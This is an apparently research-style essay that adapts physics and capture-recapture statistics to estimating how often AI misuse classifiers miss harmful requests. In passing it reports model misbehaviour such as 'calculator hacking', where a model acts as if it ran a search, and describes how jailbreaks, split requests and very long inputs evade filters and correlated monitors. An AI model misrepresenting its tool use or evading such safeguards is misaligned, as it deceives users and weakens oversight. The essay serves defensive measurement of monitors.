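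Harmful requests that the classifier missed in the reference window do not have this effect, because they add nothing to the count of flags. In general, if the false-alarm rate is the same in both windows, then to a close approximation

expected excess = N × (π_target − π_reference) × D

where N is the number of target requests and π is the prevalence in each window. An analyst who uses last month's ordinary traffic as the reference is therefore measuring how much detected misuse has increased since last month. If misuse has been steady, the expected excess is zero, whether the classifier catches ten harmful requests a week or ten thousand.

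Astronomers have run into this problem with sources that fill a telescope's whole field of view. *A background-estimation technique for the detection of extended gamma-ray structures with IACTs* (Wach, Mitchell and Mohrmann, 2024) describes a study of the region around the Geminga pulsar with H.E.S.S., an array of telescopes. The astronomers could not find an emission-free region in the field of view, so they estimated the background from regions where the emission was fainter. They detected the emission around the pulsar, but could measure it only relative to those fainter regions.

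To avoid the problem, Wach and colleagues take the background from separate observations, at least ten degrees from the plane of the Milky Way, where there are fewer sources. They exclude known sources and a half-degree circle around whatever the telescope was originally aimed at, in case there is a source there too faint to detect. An AI company could similarly leave out accounts it has banned and traffic from its own testers. It could also have reviewers read the 100 reference flags and remove the correct ones. But if they can do that reliably, they could also read the 800 target flags, which would make the subtraction unnecessary.

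### False-alarm rates that drift

The false-alarm rate may also differ between the two windows. Suppose it is 0.05% in the reference window, as measured, but 0.07% in the target window. The classifier then raises 700 false alarms in the target window, and only 100 of the 800 flags are correct. The analyst still reports 300, with an interval of 187 to 413 that excludes the true value. If the rate in the target window were 0.08%, all 800 flags would be false alarms.

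A small increase in harmless conversations about security could cause this. The classifier that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 11.5% of such conversations when they were multi-turn. At that rate, about 1,740 more of them in a million conversations would produce the 200 additional false alarms.

Berge and colleagues call background subtraction the main source of systematic error in their field, and warn that a mistake "can even produce an artificial source". They consider the exposure ratio, τ, the hardest part to get right. When the excess is small compared with the background, a tiny error in τ is enough to produce a false detection. Cousins and colleagues also list a detection of the Crab nebula by the Milagro observatory, with an excess of 9,717 events over a background of about 2.1 million. An error of half a percent in τ could alone have accounted for that excess.

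A common precaution is to keep the two observations close together in time. *A new method of reconstructing very-high-energy gamma-ray spectra* (2014) recommends alternating between on and off, because the weather changes and the optics degrade. Wach and colleagues allow gaps of up to a few years, but only between observations with the same hardware configuration. They then look for the closest match on properties that affect the background rate, including the telescope's angle and the transparency of the air. For a classifier, a new version or threshold would be equivalent to a hardware change, and a reference window from before the change would be of little use.

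Another option is to take both counts at the same time. Many telescopes now point slightly to one side of the source and measure the background on the opposite side of the same field of view. A company could likewise compare two groups of users in the same week. This removes drift over time, but the groups may ask for different things. Vetted business customers, for example, might attempt less misuse and also send fewer of the odd requests that cause false alarms.

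Cranmer points out in *Frequentist Hypothesis Testing with Background Uncertainty* that the test of no source covers only the counting error in the background measurement, so it makes no allowance for drift. An analyst can add drift as a separate uncertainty. If the false-alarm rate could plausibly differ by 20% between the windows, the 500 expected false alarms have an extra standard error of 100. Combined with the counting error of 57, this gives about 115, and the excess is only 2.6 standard errors from zero. Making both windows ten times longer would cut the counting error from 19% of the excess to 6%, but the error from drift would stay at 33%.

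### How much rates moved in ChatGPT traffic

Whether 20% is a reasonable allowance depends on how quickly AI traffic changes. Berge and colleagues found that the background pattern across their camera varied by less than 3% near the centre between patches of sky. OpenAI has published comparable evidence for ChatGPT, but it covers how often the model misbehaves, not how often a classifier raises false alarms or misses misuse.

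In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave once released. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the results.

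Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The researchers also tried assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model, which is closer to what an analyst does with a reference window. The simulation did no better overall than this assumption. But 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the invented example, a change in the false-alarm rate by a factor of 1.6 would account for the entire excess.

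Some of that change came from the new model rather than the users. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply both to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period and to conversations from its own. The two sets, about two months apart, differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, arose because the simulation did not reproduce the production system faithfully. The factor of 2.5 is more relevant to an analyst with a reference window, because a classifier running in production does not rely on a simulated environment.

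Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one deployment to the next. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI was also updating its system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model). The researchers suggest using the most recent traffic for forecasts. When they used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

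This is fairly strong evidence that rates in AI traffic can shift by tens of percent or more within months, so a 20% allowance for drift may well be too small. False-alarm rates could be steadier than misbehaviour rates, but a company would have to measure that for its own classifier.

The study provides no evidence about misses because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the rates used to check them. If the graders had overlooked half of all cases in both, the forecasts and the rates would both have been halved, and the forecasts would have looked just as accurate.

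## Tag-and-probe: measuring one detector on cases another has found

Background subtraction gives the number of correct flags, but estimating misses from that number also requires a detection rate. To measure that rate, an analyst needs cases shown to be harmful by evidence other than the classifier's flag. Collider physicists have the same problem with muons, heavy relatives of the electron. They want to know what share of muons a detector misses, but they have no list of the missed ones. Their solution, tag-and-probe, uses particles that come in pairs.

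### Muons in pairs

A Z boson is an unstable particle that sometimes decays into two muons. The physicist selects one of them, the tag, with strict tests that leave little doubt that it is a muon. The other, the probe, has to pass only loose tests. If the combined mass of the two, calculated from their energies and momenta, is close to that of a Z boson, then the probe is very probably a muon too, whether or not the detector under test responded to it. The detector's efficiency is

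ε = N_pass / (N_pass + N_fail)

where N_pass is the number of probes that the detector registered and N_fail the number that it missed. The pass/fail ratio, N_pass / N_fail, equals ε / (1 − ε), the same conversion as in Ranucci's calculation. Unlike the requests in a benign window, every probe belongs to the class that the detector should catch, so each failure is a miss.

The probe must still leave a trace somewhere, or the physicist would not know about it. Usually a part of the detector independent of the one under test has to find the probe, according to *Muon reconstruction and identification efficiency in ATLAS* (2020). ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, has an inner detector close to the collision point and a muon spectrometer farther out, and each can supply probes for the other. *Track and Vertex Reconstruction with the ATLAS Inner Detector*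 (2026) reports that the inner detector's efficiency for muons, measured with probes from the spectrometer, was above 99.7% almost everywhere.

CMS, another experiment at the same collider, tested 137 new muon chambers on muon tracks it had reconstructed without them. *Efficiency measurements of GEM GE1/1 chambers* (2026) reports an average efficiency of about 93.3%. The average was about 96% for the 108 chambers without electrical shorts, which implies roughly 83% for the other 29.

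The detector under test must also play no part in choosing the sample. Colliders produce far more collisions than anyone can store, so a system called the trigger selects which to keep. If the trigger kept a collision because it had detected the probe, its measured efficiency would be 100%. CMS avoids this by using collisions that the trigger would keep for the tag alone. In *High-level hadronic tau lepton triggers of the CMS experiment in proton-proton collisions* (2026), the tag is a muon and the probe is a tau, a different particle. CMS checked the method on simulated collisions and found that it gave the right efficiencies within the uncertainties.

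ATLAS has also used tag-and-probe for jets, which are sprays of particles. *Measurements of b-jet tagging efficiency with the ATLAS detector* (2018) tests an algorithm that recognises jets containing a particular heavy quark. ATLAS selected the collisions with a separate algorithm that used none of the information under test. The uncertainties were 2% to 12%, much larger than for muons, but a second method gave compatible results.

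### Impurities among the probes

Some pairs consist of two unrelated particles whose combined mass happens to be near that of the Z. These accidental pairs have a broad spread of masses, while genuine pairs form a narrow peak, so physicists can separate them statistically. CMS fits a peak and a smooth background to the masses of pairs with passing probes and of pairs with failing probes, and counts only the pairs attributed to the peaks. *Performance of CMS muon reconstruction from proton-proton to heavy ion collisions* (2024) gives an example from collisions between lead nuclei, where the fit yielded an efficiency of 96.8% ± 0.2%.

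The correction can be large. ATLAS's muon probes were about 99.9% pure, but electrons are harder to isolate. *Electron performance measurements with the ATLAS detector* (2011) lists 870 genuine electrons and 460 impostors among the probes from Z decays in one low energy range. If 80% of the genuine electrons passed a test and none of the impostors did, the uncorrected efficiency would be 696 / 1,330, or 52%. At higher energies there were 3,710 genuine electrons and 160 impostors. For the strictest selection, the relative uncertainty of the efficiency was 8.0% at the lower energies and 3.6% at the higher ones. Counting error contributed 3.5% and 0.9%, and most of the rest came from subtracting the impostors.

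### From one parent particle to another

Physicists measure the efficiency on muons from Z bosons, because they can find those muons, and then apply it to muons from other sources. CMS explicitly assumes that the efficiency is "independent of the type of parent particle" that produced the muon, provided the two muons are far enough apart that detecting one does not affect detecting the other.

The reasoning is that a muon's parent particle affects detection only through the muon's momentum, direction and surroundings. These can differ a lot between parents. *Performance of CMS muon reconstruction in pp collision events* (2012) compares muons from Z bosons with muons from a lighter particle, the J/ψ. In the central part of the detector, the same strict selection accepted 98.4% of the J/ψ muons and 96.4% of the Z muons. CMS attributes the gap partly to a small bias from the trigger and partly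 to the muons' different momenta and directions. The effect was larger in ATLAS's simulations of electrons. When a J/ψ came from the decay of a heavier particle, other debris often surrounded its electrons, and the efficiency was significantly lower.

The assumption fails badly if the particles are of a different kind. ATLAS's inner detector finds over 99.7% of isolated muons, but in simulations it reconstructs only 80% to 85% of all charged particles in its central region. Many of those it misses collide with the detector's material before leaving enough of a track. Physicists therefore measure efficiencies separately for each range of momentum and direction, and some reweight the probes to match the particles they are studying.

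### A second route to harmful requests

The probes for a misuse classifier are requests that a company has confirmed as harmful without relying on that classifier. A user might report a conversation, outside investigators might trace an attack back to an account, or another classifier might flag a request that a reviewer then confirms. The company then checks which of these requests the first classifier flagged.

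Suppose the second route finds 200 harmful requests in a month, and the classifier flagged 150 of them. The detection rate is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 68.6% to 80.5% if the requests are independent. Staff can also read the other 50 to see what the classifier missed.

*RealHarm* (2025) similarly tested several moderation systems on a collection of real failures of language-model applications. Such a collection can include only failures that somebody noticed. *RealHarm* counted an unsafe conversation as caught if any single message triggered the system's filters, and measured false alarms on a set of safe conversations.

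Impurities distort the rate here too. If 20 of the 200 requests were harmless and the classifier correctly ignored them, it flagged 150 of the 180 harmful ones, or 83%. A company has no mass peak to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, so it has to rely on reviewers, whose mistakes directly affect the measured rate.

Keeping the classifier from influencing which cases are selected is harder than it is at a collider. Investigators often start from a flag, and cases found that way would give a detection rate of 100%. If the classifier blocks what it flags, a sample built from victims' reports would contain mostly misses, because blocked requests cause no harm for victims to report. To avoid both problems, the second route should use requests as users sent them, before the classifier acted, and reviewers should not see the flags.

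An account could link the tag to the probes, as the Z boson links the two muons. Investigators would confirm one harmful request as the tag, then read the account's other requests. Any further harmful ones would be probes. But requests from one account tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that had found the tag would probably flag the probes as well. CMS guards against a similar problem by requiring the two muons to be well separated.

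### Capture–recapture

The company can also estimate how many harmful requests there were. If reviewers confirmed 600 of the classifier's flags that month, and those are 75% of the total, the total is 600 / 0.75 = 800. The full table is then:

| | Found by the second route | Not found by the second route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 50 | 150 (estimated) | 200 |
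| Total | 200 | 600 | 800 |

Ecologists count animals this way and call it capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they marked. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which engineers use for defects in products. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that it requires the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both.

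The estimator tends to be slightly too high in small samples, and Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For the invented month it gives 799 harmful requests, with an approximate 95% interval of 744 to 854. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the same method to two text classifiers. In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword search flagged 49 and a semantic classifier flagged 56, with 30 flagged by both. Together they found 75, and the estimated total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. The paper presents this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a real total, because the estimate is too low when two classifiers tend to find the same cases.

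### When both routes find the same cases easy

The size of this error follows from a short derivation. Suppose there are N harmful cases. The classifier flags each with some probability a, and the second route finds it with some probability b. Both probabilities can vary from case to case, but for any given case the two outcomes are independent. On average,

cases found by the second route = N × mean(b)

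cases found by both = N × mean(ab)

The measured detection rate is the second of these divided by the first, or mean(ab) / mean(b). The covariance of a and b, which is positive when cases with a high a also tend to have a high b, is by definition

Cov(a, b) = mean(ab) − mean(a) × mean(b)

Substituting for mean(ab) gives

measured rate = mean(a) + Cov(a, b) / mean(b)

The true detection rate is mean(a), so the last term is the bias.

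Suppose half of 1,000 harmful cases are easy, perhaps because they name a weapon outright. The classifier catches 90% of these and the second route 80%. The other half are hard, and the rates are 30% and 20%. The expected counts are:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Found by the second route | 400 | 100 | 500 |
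| Found by both | 360 | 30 | 390 |

The measured detection rate is 390 / 500 = 78%, but the true rate is 60%. The formula gives the same 18-point difference, since the covariance is 0.39 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18. Capture–recapture would put the total at 769 instead of 1,000 and the number of misses at 169 instead of 400. More data would not help, because ten times as many cases would still give 78%.

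If the covariance is positive, the measured detection rate is too high and the estimated total too low, so a company can treat them as an upper and a lower bound, respectively. Positive covariance is likely, because almost any method finds crude requests more easily than carefully disguised ones. But victims' reports about requests that the classifier failed to block would produce a negative covariance.

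Physicists meet the same bias on a smaller scale. CMS cut the background among its probes from J/ψ decays by about a factor of three by requiring each probe to leave a typical muon signal in the calorimeter, another part of the detector. According to CMS's simulations, this requirement also raised the measured efficiency by 1% to 2%, because the calorimeter signal was slightly correlated with the number of hits in the muon chambers. ATLAS found a bias of 0.1% to 0.7% in its earlier muon measurements and reduced it about fivefold by measuring the contributions from different parts of the detector separately.

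Both experiments could measure these biases because they have detailed simulations that record every muon. They run tag-and-probe on the simulated data and compare the result with the true efficiency. They also often use the ratio of the measured efficiency to the simulated one, so any bias common to both cancels. A company could run the same check on invented attacks, but the result would depend on whether those attacks had the same mix of easy and hard cases as real misuse.

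### Reducing the bias

The bias disappears if either a or b is the same for every case. A company can make b constant by having people review randomly chosen requests, provided that the reviewers recognise crude and disguised misuse equally well. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) simulated a random second sample for disease surveillance, with 500 true cases among 5,000 people. Chapman's estimate averaged 697 because some of the diagnoses were wrong. Estimators designed for error-prone diagnoses and a random sample averaged between 496 and 501, but their confidence intervals were hundreds of cases wide when only 100 people were sampled. Misuse is much rarer than the disease in this simulation. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 random requests to find 200 harmful ones.

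A cheaper option is a second detector that responds to a different signal, as ATLAS's spectrometer and inner detector do. Another language model is the obvious candidate, and *Beyond Simulations* (2026) used one as a second detector for a mental-health chatbot, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two related models both answered a question wrongly, one pair gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. It also found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so the problem may get worse as companies upgrade their classifiers.

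Researchers can check directly whether two safeguards fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes prompts optimised to get past one safeguard and scores them with all the others. In a related comparison, with each safeguard attacked separately, the most strongly correlated pair were two classifiers that read the same model's internal states at different depths. Anthropic has also compared a classifier that reads internal states with ones that read only the text. Such tests measure the overlap between two detectors only for the attacks tried.

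*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tests a very different signal. Its "active monitoring" combines a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model gives harmful answers. It caught only 4.1% of jailbreaks that led to harmful outputs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and did worse overall than a classifier that the researchers kept retraining. But it was better at detecting new kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data.

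Finding probes with such a detector would take reviewers a lot of work. If a million requests contained 1,000 jailbreaks of this sort, it would find 41 and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms, which reviewers would have to read. An estimated detection rate of 75% based on 41 probes would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even if the two detectors use different signals, their misses may not be independent, because a skilled attacker may be good at evading both.

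Analysts can also estimate the rate separately within strata, or groups of similar cases. In the invented example, the classifier flagged 360 of the 400 easy cases that the second route found, or 90%, and 30 of the 100 hard ones, or 30%. Dividing all its flags in each stratum by these rates gives 450 / 0.9 = 500 easy cases and 150 / 0.3 = 500 hard ones. The estimated total is 1,000 and the detection rate is 600 / 1,000 = 60%, both correct. The analyst has to weight the strata by these estimated totals, because weighting them by the second route's 400 and 100 cases would give 78% again.

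Stratifying works only if the analyst can tell which cases are hard and if cases within a stratum are about equally hard. A stratum called "biology", for example, could contain both blunt and disguised requests, which would bias its estimate. Stratifying also leaves fewer cases for each estimate. The 95% interval for 30 in 100 is about 22% to 40%, which puts the number of hard cases between about 380 and 685.

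Statistical models can allow for dependence between the two routes, but they need additional information. Two routes provide three counts: cases found by both, by the first alone and by the second alone. These are just enough to estimate the total and the two detection rates if the routes are independent. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) notes that a model with dependence has more parameters than there are observed counts, so it needs further assumptions. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size*, use counts from several strata to estimate the dependence. Their model did better than its competitors in simulations, but this does not establish that it suits misuse data.

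Adding a third route gives seven counts instead of three, but the estimate still requires an assumption. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples. The first catches half of the population. The second catches 60% of those that the first caught and 50% of the rest, and the third catches half of everyone independently. Together they catch 87.5%. Treating the first two samples as independent, despite the small dependence between them, gives an estimate of 95.4%, which understates the missed share by nearly a factor of three.

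### Cases that neither route can see

ATLAS's muon spectrometer covers some angles that its inner detector does not. Tag-and-probe with two independent detectors is impossible there, so ATLAS compares the number of Z decays it records with the number in its simulations. This works because physicists can predict fairly well how many Z decays should produce muons at those angles, but nobody has a comparable theory of how many people will misuse an AI model.

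A company may have no route that finds some kinds of misuse. Someone could split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts and never harm anyone who would report it. For these requests, both a and b would be close to zero. Suppose the invented month had 200 such requests on top of the estimated 800. The true total would be 1,000 and the detection rate 60% instead of 75%. The company would still see 150 cases found by both routes, 450 by the classifier alone and 50 by the second route alone.

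## Particle identification at LHCb: reweighting the control sample to match the target

When the control sample and the target have different mixes of easy and hard cases, the analyst has to reweight the measured rates. Physicists do this routinely at LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing heavy quarks. The same calculation lets analysts use benign traffic to measure one kind of miss.

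### Efficiencies in bins

LHCb has to tell apart five kinds of charged particle: electrons, muons, pions, kaons and protons. It separates pions from kaons by measuring the angle at which a fast particle gives off light in a gas. The angle depends on the particle's speed, and speed and momentum together give its mass. At very high momentum, pions and kaons both travel at almost the speed of light, so their angles are nearly equal and the two are hard to distinguish.

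Crowding also affects identification, because a detector can attribute one particle's signal to another. *Performance of the LHCb muon detector in Run 3* (2026) reports that the chance of mistaking a proton for a muon varied by a factor of two between quiet and crowded collisions, while the share of muons identified correctly hardly changed. The proton sample averaged 120 tracks per collision, compared with a typical 50 in the previous run.

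*Selection and processing of calibration samples to measure the particle identification performance* (Aaij, Anderlini and colleagues, 2018) describes how LHCb measures its particle identification efficiencies. The experiment collects decays in which physicists can tell what each particle is without using the identification detectors. For example, a D* particle decays into a slow pion and a D⁰, which can then decay into a kaon and another pion. The kaon has the opposite charge to the slow pion, so physicists know which particle is which. Like tag-and-probe, which LHCb uses for muons, this gives them particles of a known kind for testing the detectors.

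They sort these calibration particles into bins by momentum, angle to the beam and track multiplicity, which is the number of tracks in the collision. In each bin they measure the efficiency, ε_i. Next they find the share w_i of the target's particles that falls in each bin. The efficiency for the target is

ε_target = Σ w_i ε_i

This is the same as giving each calibration particle in bin i a weight of w_i / c_i, where c_i is the share of calibration particles in that bin. Calibration particles count for more when their bin holds a larger share of the target than of the calibration sample.

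Physicists can take the target's shares from simulation if it describes the target's momenta and angles well. Otherwise they can take them from the data, provided they can separate the particles of interest from the rest. According to Aaij and colleagues, the calibration samples are so large that the size of the target sample usually limits the precision.

Physicists must also decide how fine to make the bins. *Search for the lepton-flavour violating decays B⁰ → K∗⁰τ±μ∓* (2022) describes the choice as a compromise between making bins narrow enough that the efficiency is stable within each one and wide enough that each contains enough particles. Analysts choose the binning variables to suit the measurement. The bins in *Studies on R_K with Large Dilepton Invariant-Mass, Scalable Pythonic Fitting* (2024) include the year of data-taking, which allows for changes in the detector over time.

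### Reweighted and true efficiencies

LHCb tested the idea in simulation before it had any data. In *Roadmap for selected key measurements of LHCb*, Adeva, Adinolfi and colleagues (2009) compared pions from D* decays with pions from the decay of a heavier particle, the B⁰. More of the B⁰ pions had momenta too high for the detector to distinguish them reliably from kaons. The distributions of identification scores therefore differed overall, but looked consistent within bins of momentum. Reweighting with 48 intervals of momentum and 22 of transverse momentum (the part at right angles to the beam) made the two distributions agree much better. A small difference remained, which the collaboration could not yet explain.

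In *Measurement of prompt hadron production ratios in pp collisions*, an early LHCb paper, Aaij, Abellan Beteta and colleagues (2012) counted protons, kaons and pions in collisions at 0.9 and 7 TeV. All the calibration decays came from the 7 TeV data, so the track multiplicities differed between calibration and target, especially at 0.9 TeV. Within each bin of angle and transverse momentum, they reweighted the calibration particles using six ranges of momentum and four of multiplicity.

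They then ran the whole procedure on simulated collisions, where they knew every particle's identity, and compared the reweighted efficiencies with the true ones. The two agreed well in most bins, but not at low transverse momentum. To make the simulated measurement come out right there, they had to multiply the efficiencies by these factors:

| | 0.9 TeV | 7 TeV |
|---|---|---|
| Protons | 1.33 | 1.10 |
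| Kaons | 0.90 | 0.86 |

They gave each factor an uncertainty of 0.11. At higher transverse momentum they found no bias, but still added a 3% uncertainty to cover the scatter.

A factor of 1.33 means the reweighted efficiency was about a quarter too low, even after the physicists matched both momentum and multiplicity. They attributed the error to imperfections in the reweighting. The method has since become much more accurate. According to *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023), LHCb measured identification efficiencies to within a few tenths of a percent during its first two runs, which ended in 2018.

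### When reweighting gives the right answer

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) defines it as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the distribution of the response, given the inputs, stays the same. For a misuse classifier the response is whether it raises a flag, and the inputs are the features that define the bins, such as a request's length and language. The transfer assumption from the first section then needs to hold only within each bin:

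P(flag | harmful, bin i, target) = P(flag | control, bin i)

This is weaker than assuming equal rates overall, but it still requires that, within each bin, either the detection rate is the same for every case or the control and target cases have the same mix of easy and hard ones. The analyst also has to know the target's shares, w_i, and the bins must meet the overlap condition.

### A filter that only has to recognise biology

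Benign traffic usually cannot meet the within-bin condition, because a working classifier flags harmful requests more often than benign ones. An exception is a classifier whose task has nothing to do with harm.

Suppose a company screens requests in two stages. A fast filter picks out requests about biology, and a slower classifier then scores those for misuse. If the filter misses a harmful biology request, the classifier never scores it and the request goes unflagged.

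The filter should flag every biology request, including a student's question about cell membranes, so the share of benign biology questions it fails to flag is a true miss rate. As with the probes in tag-and-probe, the company must find these questions without using the filter. For instance, reviewers could read a random sample of requests from university accounts and keep the ones about biology.

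In this invented example, the company sorts requests into three strata:

| Kind of biology request | Share of benign | Share of harmful | Filter's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 80% | 30% | 98% |
| Short, in another language | 15% | 20% | 90% |
| Very long | 5% | 50% | 40% |

An analyst who applies the overall benign rate to harmful requests would calculate

detection rate = 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 93.9%

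and report a miss rate of 6.1%. Reweighting to the harmful shares gives

detection rate = 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 67.4%

and a miss rate of 32.6%, more than five times as high. Both calculations use the same three detection rates. The difference comes from very long inputs, which are rare among benign questions and make up half of the harmful ones. (The figures are invented, but very long inputs do cause trouble for some real detectors.)

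The 32.6% is the share of harmful requests that the second classifier never scores, which is u in the earlier formula u + (1 − u)v. If the second classifier misses 20% of those it does score, the overall miss rate is about 46%. The company still needs harmful requests to measure that 20%, but it knows from the benign questions that it misses at least 32.6%, however good its second classifier is.

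That conclusion depends on the filter recognising harmful biology requests as often as benign ones of the same length and language. People with something to hide may avoid technical terms or use code words, which students have no reason to do. If the filter caught 80% of short, harmful requests in English instead of 98%, its overall miss rate would be 38.0%, and the results on benign questions would not reveal the difference.

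### Effective sample size

Reweighting makes an estimate less precise because a few cases with large weights can dominate it. In the example, each short English question has a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and each very long one 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. Of 1,000 benign questions, the 50 very long ones account for half the total weight.

The effective sample size expresses the loss. It is the number of cases drawn directly from the target mix that would give about the same precision. If the results vary equally in every stratum, the variance of a weighted average is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum. For n control cases this leads to

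n_eff = n / Σ (w_i² / c_i)

The three terms are 0.1125, 0.2667 and 5, which add up to 5.379. The 1,000 benign questions are therefore as informative as about 186 harmful ones.

A direct calculation from the three detection rates gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for the reweighted miss rate and an approximate 95% interval of 26% to 39%. The unweighted estimate of 6.1% is wrong, despite its smaller standard error of 0.8 points.

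*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the variance stays limited if the ratio of target share to control share is bounded. When no weight exceeds 10, for example, the effective sample size is at least a tenth of the real one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise in which the analyst raises the weights to a power between zero (no reweighting) and one (full reweighting). Taking the square root of the weights in the biology example increases the effective sample size from 186 to 674, but gives an estimated miss rate of about 15%, less than half the true figure.

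A better remedy is to collect more of the cases that contribute most to the variance. In the example, nearly 98% of it comes from the 50 very long questions. If the company tested 706 very long questions, 173 in other languages and 121 short English ones, still 1,000 in total, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points. It would need to search about 14,000 benign biology requests to find 706 very long questions. LHCb does something similar with protons. One of its calibration decays is so common that the experiment discards most of the events, but it keeps a larger fraction of the scarcer ones with high transverse momentum.

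### Strata without control cases

Now suppose that the benign sample contains no very long inputs at all. The analyst knows the detection rates for the other two strata, which contribute 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 47.4% to the overall rate. The filter might catch every very long harmful request or none of them, so

47.4% ≤ detection rate ≤ 97.4%

and the miss rate is somewhere between 2.6% and 52.6%. The width of this range, 50 points, is the share of harmful requests in the stratum that nobody has tested. A million more short questions would not narrow it.

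Software that skips empty bins and rescales the remaining weights would hide the gap, because it would calculate 47.4 / 50 = 94.8% and report a miss rate of 5.2%. A regression model has a similar weakness. If the analyst fits the detection rate as a function of length on short inputs and extends the curve to very long ones, the result depends on the shape of the curve. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* notes that methods of this type rely on a correctly specified model.

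An analyst can narrow the range with the more defensible assumption that the filter does no better on very long inputs than on short ones in other languages. It then catches at most 90% of the very long inputs, so the overall miss rate is at least 7.6%. The upper end stays at 52.6%. Testing the filter on a handful of very long questions would still leave a wide range. If it flagged two of five, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the catch rate in that stratum would run from 5% to 85%. The overall miss rate could then be anywhere between about 10% and 50%, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

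Aaij and colleagues (2012) had too few calibration particles in one region of low transverse momentum, so they left that region out of their results. This was reasonable, because physicists can publish a measurement for only the region they understand. But if a company leaves out very long inputs, its estimate does not cover half its misuse.

### Learning the mix of harmful requests

So far the example has taken the harmful shares of 30%, 20% and 50% as given. In practice a company would have to infer them from the harmful requests it knows about, and its own classifiers will have found many of those.

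Suppose there are 1,000 harmful biology requests. The filter flags 294 of the short English ones, 180 of those in other languages and 200 of the very long ones. Even if reviewers recognise all 674 as harmful, very long inputs make up only 30% of these known cases, compared with 50% of all harmful requests, because the filter misses them most often. Reweighting to match the known cases therefore gives a miss rate of 21.3% instead of the true 32.6%.

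The analyst can correct for this as in stratified capture–recapture, by dividing each count by the filter's detection rate for that stratum. This gives 300, 200 and 500 requests, which recovers the true shares only if no later step selects some strata more than others. The second classifier may well do so. If it catches 80% of short harmful requests and 40% of very long ones, dividing by the filter's rates alone gives shares of 40%, 27% and 33%, and a miss rate of 23.5%. Correcting for the second classifier as well would require its detection rates on harmful requests, which cannot be estimated from the benign questions. If the company has never caught anyone in a stratum, no correction can recover that stratum.

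LHCb has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because selecting protons with the identification detectors changes the sample's mix of momenta. To learn the target's mix, Aaij and colleagues (2012) loosened the identification requirements. This distorted the mix less and still separated the particle types reasonably well. A company could similarly lower its thresholds for a random sample of traffic and have reviewers read whatever is newly flagged.

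Estimating the shares from a small sample adds further uncertainty. If the company used 60 harmful requests, and had somehow drawn them at random, the shares alone would give the miss rate a standard error of about 3.6 points. Measuring the filter on 1,000 benign questions contributes an error of the same size, so the combined standard error is about 5 points.

Unlike proton momenta, the shares can also change in response to the filter, because people whose requests fail may try again with longer ones. If very long inputs rose from 50% to 80% of harmful requests, and the other two kinds shrank in proportion, the miss rate would rise from 32.6% to 49.0%. The filter's detection rate in each stratum and every measurement on benign traffic would stay the same.

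An analyst who trusts the three detection rates but knows nothing about the harmful shares can say only that the miss rate is between 2% and 60%, the rates for the best and worst strata. The relevant figure is 60% for someone who has discovered that very long inputs often get past the classifier.

### Errors that control samples do not reveal

Physicists usually check their efficiencies on a control channel, a decay whose rate they already know. If the measured rate agrees with the known one, they are more confident in the efficiencies they use for a decay nobody has measured. In *The DL Advocate*, Golutvin, Iniukhin and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how large an error could go undetected in such a check.

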